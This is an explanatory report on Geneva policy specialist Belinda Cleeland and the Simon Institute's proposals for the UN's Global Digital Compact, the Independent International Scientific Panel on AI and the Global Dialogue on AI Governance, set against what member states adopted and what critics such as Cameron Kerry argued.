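# Belinda Cleeland and the Simon Institute on AI governance at the United Nations

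## Cleeland's career and the UN processes she works on

Belinda Cleeland is a policy specialist in Geneva who has served as Director of Policy at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (the Institute), a think tank that advises diplomats on the governance of advanced AI. She previously researched international standards and, before that, worked in risk governance, the study and practice of how institutions identify, assess, manage and communicate risks, especially those that no single actor controls. The Institute has concentrated on three United Nations undertakings. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. It committed them to create the other two: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), in which 40 experts assess evidence but make no rules, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance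 (the Dialogue), a meeting of governments and other participants that first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

### Education and posts

The main source for Cleeland's career is *Belinda Cleeland*, an undated biography from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that lists her as a member of its advisory board. She comes from Australia and has two first degrees from the University of Melbourne, one in biochemistry and genetics and the other in political science and French, and a master's in international affairs from the Graduate Institute in Geneva. She worked at the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a science-based think tank, and later became Head of Research and Innovation at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the post she held before the Simon Institute hired her. At the Simon Institute, she has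 led the content team, which synthesises research and develops policy recommendations for the UN and other multilateral bodies.

CSER gives no date for her move to the Institute, but she had joined by November 2024, when the biography was online. Its figure of 15 years in Geneva's international sector fits a text from about 2024, since she was on the IRGC's staff by 2010. Her title of Director of Policy is well supported only for late 2024, and it is uncertain whether she still holds it in December 2026.

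### Risk governance at the IRGC

The IRGC grew out of informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025) recount in *The International Risk Governance Council* that the group thought many risks were too broad for any one body to manage or control. The council was an independent foundation in Geneva from 2003 to 2012, funded by the Swiss government and companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re. It then worked from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, until 2023. It studied nanotechnology, bioenergy, synthetic biology and many other subjects, but its programme always centred on the general theory of how to govern risk.

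Cleeland worked on that general theory. In November 2011, she and Michel Maila, an IRGC board member, gave the introductory presentation at a roundtable on how to spot emerging risks and respond early. The roundtable was part of an IRGC conference in Lausanne on the lessons of industrial accidents such as Fukushima. According to IRGC (2011), their audience included people from Nestlé, Swiss Re, the OECD and the government of Singapore. The presentation had the same title as IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* (2010), a report on twelve factors that make new risks more likely or more severe.

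Cleeland had a supporting role in that report, as one of two IRGC staff members who assisted. The principal authors were John D. Graham, a dean at Indiana University, and the participants in a December 2009 workshop, including Maila. A month after the conference, Cleeland published her own article on the same material, *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks* (Cleeland, 2011). It identifies the factors that matter most for systemic risks, which typically cross borders and economic sectors. But a note credits her with having "compiled" the text, and she writes about what the IRGC believes and stresses. The article is good evidence of what she knew and worked on, but weaker evidence of her own views.

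The IRGC aimed to explain how risks come about, rather than to list the important ones. Cleeland compares the factors to the soil conditions that decide whether a seed grows, and suggests one way to group them. Four are structural: scientific unknowns, loss of safety margins, positive feedback and varying susceptibilities to risk. Three are societal: social dynamics, technological advances, and conflicts about interests, values and science. The other five concern the decisions of people and institutions: temporal complications, communication, information asymmetries, perverse incentives and malicious acts. The IRGC said that risk may emerge when nobody investigates a technology properly before its release or monitors its effects afterwards, but that overly strict rules may hold back innovation.

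The list is based on a theory of causation, which the 2010 report illustrates with letters. Factors A, B and E may together produce a risk, but so may A, B, C and D, or C, E and J. No factor is enough by itself, and no single combination is necessary. A manager who removes factor A prevents the first two combinations but not the third.

In the article, Cleeland therefore insists on looking at whole systems. She cites Toyota, whose chief quality officer admitted during a safety scandal that the company had not looked carefully enough at how parts performed together inside the car under different conditions. Complex systems may also respond to a shock only after a long delay, or change abruptly once they pass a threshold, as when a fishery collapses. Some do not readily return to their earlier state once the shock is over. For example, unemployment that rises in a recession tends to stay high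 long after the recession has ended.

The article covers three of the twelve factors in detail, starting with the loss of safety margins. A system's safety margin is the gap between the stress on it and the stress it can cope with. As connections between its parts multiply and speed up, each part can affect the others almost at once, and the margin disappears. Separate failures may then interact in ways nobody foresaw, or one failure may spread, as when the collapse of a large financial institution brings down others or a single electrical malfunction causes a widespread blackout. Firewalls can limit the spread, as can redundancy if each part can also function on its own in an emergency. But spare capacity costs money and brings no benefit until something goes wrong, so shareholders or taxpayers press organisations to cut it. A measure against one risk can also backfire by using up the safety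 margin that held back another.

Positive feedback amplifies a disturbance instead of damping it, whether the result is good or bad. Warming melts permafrost, for example, which releases methane and adds to the warming. In a stock market panic, some investors sell, their selling frightens others, and prices fall further. Good connections make such a panic spread faster, but Cleeland points out that strong feedback also arises in fairly simple systems. Risk managers should therefore look for feedback, not just count connections. An effect far out of proportion to its cause is one sign of it. Feedback is not always harmful, and many systems need both the amplifying and the stabilising kind to work, so analysts have to judge the balance between them.

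Varying susceptibilities concern the people exposed to a risk rather than the system. Rising seas threaten some coasts more than others, depending on the slope of the land, the buildings on it and the storms that reach it. The same event may even help some people. Melting Arctic ice, for example, has opened a summer shipping route north of Russia. Experience also matters, and knowledge of what to do in an earthquake is widespread in Japan. People judge their own exposure poorly because they tend to think they are safer than others, especially when they feel in control, as smokers and drinkers do. Cleeland adds that, for many risks, history suggests that poor households and poor countries are "both more susceptible and less able to respond". An analyst who works with averages will misjudge how large a risk is and where it is heading.

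She acknowledges that the scheme's list may not be complete, that it does not replace detailed knowledge of a particular risk, and that it suggests few concrete solutions. She looks for solutions in better surveillance and data collection, more flexible organisations, and a "risk culture" of openness and humility in the early stages, which she expects to be hard to bring about. She does not mention AI.

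### Research at ISO

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, 163 of them in June 2016, with its secretariat in Geneva. Dupendant (2016), in *Case study of Regulatory Co-operation*, a draft written for the OECD during an internship at ISO, explains that ISO's standards are voluntary and that it has no means of enforcing them. But governments and industries adopt them, and they can become de facto international rules. A World Trade Organization agreement also requires states to use international standards, where these exist, when they write technical regulations. Freight containers are the best-known case: ISO published standards for them in the 1960s, and they went on to transform world trade.

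CSER describes two sides to Cleeland's job there. One was foresight, which meant trying to identify where the world would next need standards. For example, for ISO's trend report *The future has begun*, the Research and Innovation Unit collected trend reports published by governments, think tanks and other organisations, selected the trends relevant to standardisation, and sorted them under six headings: society, technology, environment, economy, politics and science.

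The other side of the work was research on the effects of standards. ISO's *Studies show standards contribute to economic growth* (2021) announced an online library of such research. It cited one study that attributed 28% of GDP growth in the Nordic countries and the UK to standards, and a French survey in which more than 66% of companies said that standards increased their profits. Both figures need some caution, because ISO members published the first study and have an interest in its result, and the French survey measured what companies believed. ISO also published a review in 2020 of studies on standards and trade. All of this is the output of an organisation or a unit, and without dates for Cleeland's time as head of the unit, none of it can be attributed to her personally.

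### The Institute and its turn to AI

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer announced the Institute in March 2021 on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They named it after Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited information and mental capacity. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) argued that civilisation can flourish in the long term only if it survives global catastrophic risks. They thought public policy was the strongest tool for coordinating against these risks, but that policymakers handled uncertainty and rare disasters badly. They therefore planned for the Institute to train policymakers and build a network of like-minded officials and researchers in Geneva. They chose the international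 level because similar organisations already worked on national policy in the United States and Britain.

The first projects Stauffer and Seifert listed included a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness for diplomats and officials who work on the Biological Weapons Convention, but nothing on AI. They planned no policy recommendations or advocacy campaigns "in the foreseeable future", partly because they thought public attention could backfire on an organisation without enough capacity. That plan later changed, and CSER describes Cleeland's team as developing policy recommendations.

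The Simon Institute came to focus on AI in stages, according to its entry in Digital Watch's directory of digital policy organisations, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. In its early years, the Institute worked on many kinds of catastrophic risk. It wrote a UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, and another with the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that can escalate, which outlined how AI might soon become a main driver of various hazards. It also raised advanced AI during the 2022–2023 review of the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. In 2023, the Institute dropped its other subjects to concentrate on AI as one of the most consequential technologies of the time. The founders had given themselves until March 2023 to produce first signs of impact, after which their board would decide whether they had succeeded. Although that deadline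 fell close to the change in focus, Digital Watch attributes the change to the importance of AI, not to a board decision.

Since then the Institute has commented on successive drafts of the Compact, made proposals for the design of the Panel and the Dialogue, and trained diplomats in Geneva and New York. According to Digital Watch, the Institute expects AI to help with development and climate change, but worries about misinformation and bias now and a loss of human control later. It also advises individual policy actors privately, and there is no public record of that work.

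Two members of the Institute's first board came from circles Cleeland also belongs to. Catherine Rhodes was then executive director of CSER, and Igor Linkov, of the US Army Corps of Engineers, later co-wrote the history of the IRGC. The overlap shows how small this field is, but it is not evidence of how Cleeland was hired.

### The UN sequence, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which published an interim report that December and a final report in September 2024. The final report recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, as AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts. Member states took up both ideas in the Compact the same month but left the details for later. Governments were still negotiating the Panel's form and function in May 2025, when Morse, Trager and Lall (2025)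 offered a design in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the legal basis of both bodies. The resolution also provides for the Panel to brief the Assembly up to twice a year, as the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, noted in a meeting (United Nations transcript). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document where scientists agree and where they do not. According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, the Panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The preliminary report was out by 1 July 2026, when The Next Web (2026) covered it, and its findings fed into the first Dialogue, scheduled to open in Geneva on 6 July.

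### Signed and unsigned work

Few public documents on these processes list Cleeland as the sole author. She wrote a 2011 article alone, but it predates the Compact by more than a decade and deals with other risks. Most of the Institute's publications on the Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue are unsigned. As Director of Policy and head of the content team, she very probably shaped much of this work, but her role doesn't establish which papers she wrote or whether she agrees with everything in them.

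A view therefore counts as Cleeland's own only where she expressed it under her name alone. Texts she signed with others express the position of all the signatories, and unsigned texts express the Institute's.

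## What the Institute asked of the Global Digital Compact

The Institute commented on the Compact at least twice while the UN was preparing it. In 2023 it sent a submission on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. In April 2024 it responded to the zero draft, the first full text that went to negotiators. There is no evidence that Cleeland worked on either document. The submission names no author, and although she was at the Institute by November 2024, it is not clear that she had joined when these documents were written.

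### The 2023 submission

The UN Secretary-General proposed the Compact in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. To prepare its contribution, the Institute held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, national delegates, companies, international officials and civil society groups. It then read what other organisations had submitted by 31 January 2023 and tried to write something that would add to those submissions. The resulting paper, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, is therefore deliberately narrow. It doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, for instance, but that is weak evidence of what the Institute thought about them.

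The Institute's diagnosis started from the way developers make these systems. It described them as "grown" through human feedback rather than designed. Developers add computing power and new capabilities appear, but nobody can predict which ones. Even the engineers cannot explain how a model reaches its conclusions, and they have no robust way to align it with human values. (The point about feedback is loose: most of a model's abilities come from an earlier stage of training on huge amounts of data, and feedback mainly shapes how the model uses them.)

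The rest of the diagnosis was that a handful of large corporations had made the main advances for at least a decade, and that individual countries found it difficult to regulate them. Since outsiders could not see inside the models either, it was hard to establish who was liable for harm.

From this the Institute drew four principles for the Compact. The boldest was that the problems of AI and their solutions converge. The Institute listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as present risks, and manipulation and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure as possible future ones. It traced all of them to weak accountability and a lack of interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a model. The argument is politically useful because it gives human rights groups and people who worry about losing control of AI a reason to back the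 same measures. But these two causes don't explain every risk on the list. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may understand its system well, and better interpretability tools would not stop it.

Another principle was to balance expertise with democratic input. The UN lacked technical knowledge, which was almost entirely in companies and universities, yet AI would affect everyone, and everyone should have a say. The Institute also wanted the Compact to support accountability for foundation models and "risk-informed development", an approach it took from the UN Development Programme. The idea is that technology helps countries develop, and development helps them cope with technology's harms. The Institute paired this with work at Oxford on differential technological development, which roughly means getting protective technologies ready before dangerous ones.

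The four recommendations were more practical. The first was a programme to build AI expertise, partly inside the UN. Experts from low- and middle-income countries would receive scholarships to go to leading AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. A proposed UN Futures Lab would hire forecasters to study likely capabilities and harms, as the research group Epoch does. Assemblies of ordinary citizens would supplement a UN board of AI experts. The Institute did not discuss whether scholarship recipients might stay abroad.

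The Institute wanted independent third parties to audit advanced systems and an international forum to coordinate the auditors, most of whom were in the United States and Britain. It modelled the forum on the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where experienced nuclear regulators share what they know with countries that are starting or expanding nuclear power programmes. The proposed forum would have spread good practice without carrying out inspections, so it was much milder than the "IAEA for AI" that people sometimes propose, which usually involves inspectors.

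The analogy has a weak point, though, because nuclear regulators have legal powers over the plants they oversee, while an AI auditor without such powers sees only what the company agrees to show. The Institute called audits a "win-win" because companies were eager to prove they could be trusted before they deployed advanced systems. That may be true of companies that expect to pass, but those that expect to fail have good reason to refuse, and the forum would have had no way to deal with a refusal.

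The recommendation on incidents partly filled this gap. Governments and companies would adopt compatible standards for reporting harm from AI and publish the reports, so that countries could learn how systems fail and come to agree on which harms were real. Low- and middle-income countries would get special attention, since incidents there often go unreported. The Institute also wanted human rights bodies to take up whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI. These rights matter because a company's employees are often the first to know about a failure.

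Finally, the Institute asked for interoperable safety standards, to be developed through bodies such as ISO, where Cleeland worked before she joined the Institute, and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. Countries with different values and laws could keep their own rules as long as these were compatible enough to prevent a race to the bottom. UN bodies, such as the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, would convene people and promote the work. Companies could contribute too. The Institute's example was Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which it described as a set of hard-coded rules. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, though the model can still break them.

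The Institute did not ask for a scientific panel or a general dialogue on AI governance, the two bodies that later took up much of its attention.

### The response to the zero draft

By April 2024, the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* had proposed both a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. The panel would report every six months, give early warnings when necessary, and support common definitions and methods of assessment. The dialogue would bring in experts from companies, universities, civil society and government AI safety institutes to compare their approaches and promote standards for non-military AI. The General Assembly would settle the terms of both bodies later. The Secretary-General would also set up a fund for AI and other emerging technologies, with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions at its launch in 2025.

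The draft included two of the Institute's 2023 requests in some form. It called on standards bodies to work together and promised more capacity building. It had no scheme for sharing AI incidents and did not mention foundation models. Its closest provision to independent audits was a line on online safety that called on technology companies to commit to "auditable public reports".

The Institute replied to the draft in seven pages. Sebastian Schmidt (2024) summarised the reply on the effective altruism forum in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. The summary, which Schmidt called imperfect, gives the Institute's main points in a line or so each, mostly without the reasoning. The Institute liked the draft's breadth and ambition. It approved of the four new bodies or mechanisms it counted in the draft, which took the text beyond vague principles, and of the effort to strengthen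 existing institutions so that the new ones would not overlap with them. It also found four things missing.

The draft referred to "AI systems" throughout, treating AI as a single technology. The Institute wanted it to separate narrow AI, which does a limited job such as reading X-rays, from advanced AI. Governments could then be cautious with advanced systems and still share the benefits of narrow ones freely. This would ease one of the main tensions in the talks, between states that want safety rules and states that want access. But the line is hard to draw because, as the Institute's own submission makes clear, a hospital may use an adapted version of a general foundation model for one narrow task.

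It also contained no red lines, by which the Institute meant thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. Asking for red lines was a large change for the Institute, which in 2023 had wanted standards that left room for "diverging values". Countries can follow different standards, but a red line works only if everyone able to cross it accepts it.

The Institute complained that the draft did not acknowledge the significant contributions to the AI supply chain made by the Global South, the usual collective name for developing countries in UN debates. Schmidt does not list these contributions, but they probably include minerals for hardware and data labelling. The draft mostly presents developing countries as recipients of training, funds and computing power. A government that also sees itself as a supplier has a stronger claim to a say in the rules.

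The last and most fundamental gap was that the draft did not specify where or how the international community would make decisions about AI. The panel would make assessments and the dialogue would be for sharing practices, but neither would decide anything. The draft recognised the "central role of the UN in supporting international AI governance", which could mean almost anything. Agreement on red lines would have been of little use without a way to determine when a system had crossed one.

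### The Advisory Body's two reports

While diplomats were negotiating the Compact, the Secretary-General's Advisory Body was working on some of the same questions. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) set out five principles: governance should be inclusive, serve the public interest, develop in step with data governance, involve all countries and many kinds of participants, and rest on the UN Charter and international law. It avoided proposing an institution, but listed seven functions that an institution or a network of them should perform, including regular scientific assessment, common standards, shared access to computing power and data, emergency response, and compliance.

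The Advisory Body estimated that scientific assessment could be in place within six to twelve months, while enforcement and an emergency capacity that included "off-switches" would each take about three years. It thought that expert assessments might appear every six months. Four months later, the zero draft set the same interval for the panel. The Advisory Body said that machines should not autonomously target and harm people, but it asked the public what should trigger other red lines and how to police them.

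The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), turned the functions into seven proposals:

- a scientific panel, with an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks
- a policy dialogue twice a year
- an exchange where standards bodies, companies and others would keep a register of AI standards, evaluate them and look for gaps
- a network for capacity development
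- a global fund
- a framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

States could use the dialogue to voluntarily share significant incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The Institute had asked for much more, including public reporting by both companies and governments. The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not include one in these proposals.

No response to either report from Cleeland or the Institute has come to light.

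### What the adopted Compact contains

Member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. The table compares the Compact with the four recommendations the Institute made in 2023 and the four gaps it named in 2024. The fact that the Compact met a request is not evidence that the Institute influenced it.

| What the Institute asked for | Result | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity building (2023) | Partly met | Partnerships on training and on access to AI resources, but no citizens' assemblies or UN forecasters |
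| Coordinated independent audits (2023) | Absent | A general commitment to accountability, including in evaluation and testing, but no forum for auditors |
| Sharing of AI incidents (2023) | Absent | No common reporting scheme and no whistleblowing rights for AI workers |
| Interoperable safety standards (2023) | Met | A call on standards bodies to develop interoperable AI standards together |
| A distinction between narrow and advanced AI (2024) | Absent | One category of AI systems |
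| Red lines (2024) | Absent | No thresholds |
| Recognition of the Global South's part in the supply chain (2024) | Absent | A commitment to stable digital supply chains, without reference to who supplies what |
| An answer on where decisions are made (2024) | Partly met | The Panel and the Dialogue, neither of which makes binding rules |

The requests that succeeded, wholly or in part, were the ones that imposed the least on governments and companies. Cooperation between standards bodies doesn't require anyone to disclose anything or give anything up. Audits, incident reports and red lines would all have imposed some obligation, and none of them is in the text. Even on capacity building, the states agreed only to explore how to fund it, in place of the zero draft's $100 million target, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*.

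The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, as adopted, has parallels with parts of the Institute's diagnosis. Member states acknowledged that a fair digital economy for everyone requires addressing the concentration of technology and market power. They also promised an accountable and transparent approach to AI throughout its life cycle, with effective human oversight. These are principles, however, and they do not specify who would be liable when a model causes harm. The Compact's section on digital skills also mentions preventing brain drain, a problem the Institute's scholarship plan had not addressed.

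The Compact covers only the "non-military domain", which also affected the debate on red lines. The one red line that the Advisory Body had been ready to state, against machines that target people, fell largely outside the Compact. In March 2026, Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation that works on digital policy, was still asking where an agenda on red lines "could realistically gain traction" at the global level.

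There are good reasons not to credit the Institute with the requests that did get in. Schmidt mentions hundreds of contributions to the Compact, including from China and Microsoft, and better standards and more training were not unusual requests. The Advisory Body has a much stronger claim to credit for the scientific panel. Two of its members, Bremmer and Schaake (2024), wrote that states had taken up several of its recommendations, and they gave the panel as their example. The zero draft came out before the Advisory Body's final report, but the interim report had already described the panel's main task.

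The Compact mainly postponed the question of where decisions are made. Global Partners Digital (2024) explained a week after the adoption that two co-facilitators would have to work out the terms of both bodies with governments and others. That took until August 2025.

### Kerry's objection

Some critics thought the UN was already trying to do too much. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, helps run a dialogue on international AI cooperation. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024), he criticized a draft of the Advisory Body's final report that had leaked in July. He did not object to cooperation, but he denied that it required global governance and argued that the Advisory Body had asserted the need for such governance without showing it.

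Kerry's main evidence was how much other groups had already done. The G7, a club of rich democracies, had produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and 53 countries had joined a group that endorsed it. The AI summits in Britain and South Korea had led several governments to found safety institutes. The OECD had written definitions that the European Union put into law. Kerry argued that small groups of like-minded countries could move quickly in a way that 193 states with very different interests could not. A network of such groups also has no single point of failure, and ideas travel through it fast. The Advisory Body had not identified any gap in existing work on AI risks, yet it wanted a policy forum and a standards exchange that looked to Kerry like a way to set global rules.

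He also rejected the comparison with climate science. The UN's climate panel can draw on many observations from all over the world, whereas a small number of experts hold most of the important information about AI. Kerry wanted the UN to concentrate on helping poorer countries get access to AI and learn to use it, where its universal membership is an advantage. A UN office for AI might be useful as a facilitator, but not as a policymaker.

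The Advisory Body's best answer is its finding that, of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, seven countries belonged to all and 118 to none. Kerry replied that the countries where AI is most advanced naturally go first, and that the count overlooks other ways to participate. But he named only nineteen countries of the Global South that take part in the networks he described, and he counted the presence of African Union leaders at G7 summits as indirect participation for countries that are not members. That is little participation for a country that has to live with the results. His point about information is stronger, but it can also support the other side. If a few companies hold most of the knowledge, that is a reason to make them share it, and the Advisory Body's interim report had proposed arrangements with companies for that purpose.

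Kerry was not writing about the Institute, and no reply from it has come to light. Much of what the Institute wanted in 2023 would have suited him, since a forum for auditors and compatible standards would link existing organisations without putting any body above them. According to Schmidt's summary, the Institute hoped for a "multilateral regime complex", and Kerry uses almost the same term for the loose networks he prefers.

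The Institute thought it a serious fault that the zero draft did not specify where the international community would make decisions, while Kerry was content for many groups to make their own. On red lines, the Institute's own diagnosis partly supports Kerry's position. If a handful of corporations build the most advanced models, an agreement among the few countries that host them could cover most of the danger, and those countries might reach it much faster than the General Assembly would. But everyone else would have to accept a definition of unacceptable risk that they had no part in writing.

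## How the UN scientific panel on AI should be designed

In the Compact, UN member states promised a scientific panel on AI but left open who would choose its members and whether governments would have to approve what they wrote. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on these questions in 2025. The Institute held workshops to support the negotiations and wrote a report on structural considerations for the Panel and the Dialogue. The only known source on that report is Digital Watch, which doesn't list the report's authors or recommendations.

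The Institute's aims for the Panel are better documented than its design. They appear in Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an undated, unsigned invitation to an event in San Francisco, which is written partly in the Institute's own voice and does not mention Cleeland. Until September 2025, the Institute's priority was a panel that could rapidly build consensus on new AI capabilities and risks, support evidence-based dialogue between countries, and win the backing of both the United States and China. The Institute also argues in the invitation that the West needs both export controls and better diplomacy to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check". This argument is awkward for an organisation that wants China's support and has a reputation for neutrality, though the invitation was meant for an American audience.

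Cleeland is a named co-author of one relevant paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, August 2024). Its 24 authors include the Institute's founders, Seifert and Stauffer. The paper drew on a July workshop held by the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. According to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so the paper shows a general position that Cleeland was willing to sign, but not her view on any single question in it.

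### The central trade-off

Governments are more likely to accept scientific findings they helped produce, but they can also use their role to soften those findings. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists write long reports and then go through a summary with representatives of 195 states, who must approve it line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out, and governments are not supposed to reopen the approved text in later climate talks. The process is slow, usually taking five to seven years per cycle, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

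Pouget and colleagues thought the trade-off would be harder to manage for AI because the field changes within months, companies own much of the best data, and many governments worry less about the risks of AI than about missing out on it. They thought no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to everyone, so they proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with deep involvement from member states, much as the IPCC does. Independent scientists under a different organisation would write the other at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. This second report would succeed one led by Yoshua Bengio, which Britain had launched in 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union.

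They also hoped the UN would avoid a purely technical process run by scientists under UN auspices, because it might dilute the material on risk and still fail to gain the political legitimacy that the UN can offer. The Panel that member states created a year later is fairly close to that description.

The Institute's aims in the invitation conflicted with this division of labour, because it wanted the Panel to have both the speed of the independent report and the political support of the UN one. It may have been adapting to the proposal already under negotiation. By February 2025 the negotiators were working from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), under which the Panel would report at least once a year.

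### Who selects the members

Neither the invitation nor the co-signed paper specifies who should appoint the UN's experts, and the negotiators considered several options. In February they envisaged open nominations under a selection committee. The zero draft of the resolution, dated 19 March 2025, instead proposed two bodies. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people, who would serve in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts.

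Robert Trager of Oxford, a core contributor to the 2024 paper, responded to that draft with Julia Morse and Ranjit Lall. They wanted to replace the 40 individuals with a council of 40 member states, elected for three years, with some seats reserved for each region and a norm of always including the leading AI countries. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies would screen applicants for an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and propose a slate for the council to approve. Governments would thus influence the choice of experts but not sit on the committee. The precedent was civil aviation, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical body.

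For balance, CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked for experts who could speak for "pro-innovation approaches" to governance. Choosing scientists for their views on regulation is a strange way to get an impartial assessment, though a panel whose members all distrusted the industry would also have been a poor one.

Resolution 79/325 created a single body of 40 members. The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist, and the whole General Assembly appoints the members, a task the Oxford proposal had reserved for a council. There were more than 2,600 candidates. According to UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed them, and those chosen serve for three years.

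The appointments brought in a good range of backgrounds. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists, among others, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda, a physician who is chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, and the Tokyo professor who chairs the Japanese Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy. But this range also creates practical problems. Oweke notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the members meet mostly online and that few of them know how the UN works.

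### What part governments play

Developing and developed countries disagreed most sharply over the role of governments. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which they could guide the Panel's administration and governance. He says developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. This is one side's account, but the positions make sense. A country with few AI researchers has little informal influence over a scientific body, so it gains more from a formal role for its government than a country with many researchers, which can expect its scientists to be well represented anyway.

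On this question the paper that Cleeland co-signed was closer to the developing countries. Pouget and colleagues wanted scientists and policymakers to write the UN report together, and thought the work of reaching consensus would be valuable in itself, since the same officials also deal with AI at home and in other international forums. They considered three existing bodies as models:

- The IPCC, which they preferred, though they conceded that it might be too ambitious. Later bodies had failed to gain the same influence, and the IPCC itself was becoming more politicised.
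- The platform on biodiversity known as IPBES, where states help set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, usually in less detail. It also draws on government reports and indigenous knowledge, but this flexibility has cost it some consistency and relevance to policy.
- The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, where governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts but do not approve them.

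They thought the radiation committee's lighter approach would suit AI less well. It works partly because of conditions that don't hold for AI: radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it stays away from economic benefits and safety standards.

Under the Oxford proposal, governments would have had power over the text, but no single government could have blocked it. Any state on the council could have added a footnote of dissent. Changing the experts' wording or approving the report would have required a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states if all of them voted. Morse and colleagues chose voting over the IPCC's consensus because the Panel would have had only a year for each report. Their rule protects well against one obstructive government but less well against a large coalition, which could have rewritten a finding over the scientists' objections.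 The IPCC's scientists can prevent such a change.

The resolution includes none of these arrangements. The Panel has no plenary of member states like those of the IPCC and IPBES, which decide the rules of procedure, including how to prepare and approve reports. Its own bureau, made up of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to both write the rules and apply them. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". Developed countries got most of what they wanted, largely because the text does not specify these arrangements.

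Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own role. UN agencies compete for mandates and for shrinking donations, and delegates feared that this would influence the advice the Panel received. They wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They did not want the secretariat to be in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred a working group drawn from many agencies. Yet *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) states that the secretariat is in that office. If both accounts are right, the vague resolution failed to secure even a point on which the governments had agreed.

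### How industry ties are handled

Almost everyone in the negotiations wanted to protect the Panel from the large technology companies, but the Panel also needs those companies' experts and data.

In their 2024 paper, which concentrated on data, Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect information from companies, such as test results and figures on how people use their models, and filter and anonymise it where necessary before passing it to scientists. National AI safety institutes seemed well placed to do this. Reporting requirements could push companies to take part, and "safe harbor" rules could reduce their risk by protecting them from some legal consequences of disclosure. Without a legal duty to disclose, though, the idea has the same weakness as the audits the Institute proposed in 2023.

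The Oxford proposal, by Morse and colleagues, would have barred from the expert committee anyone who worked for a company or a government, or who earned significant sums consulting for one, though former employees could apply. Four working groups of 15 to 20 outside specialists would prepare material for the committee, and each group could include up to three people with ties to industry. Companies would also have an advisory council that met at least three times a year. It could comment on drafts and, if its members were unanimous, add footnotes to the final report. A civil society council would have the same rights.

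The Institute may have had a loose connection to this proposal. Its authors thank a Kevin Kohler for feedback, and GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre, lists a man of that name as a senior technology policy specialist at the Institute. Even if he is the same person, his feedback does not mean that he or the Institute endorsed the proposal.

The adopted Panel is less strict about company employees. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which, Oweke notes, are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The Oxford limit would have allowed a larger share, 15 to 20 per cent, but only in the working groups that prepared material. The committee that wrote the annual report would have had no current company employees, whereas the Panel includes them as full members.

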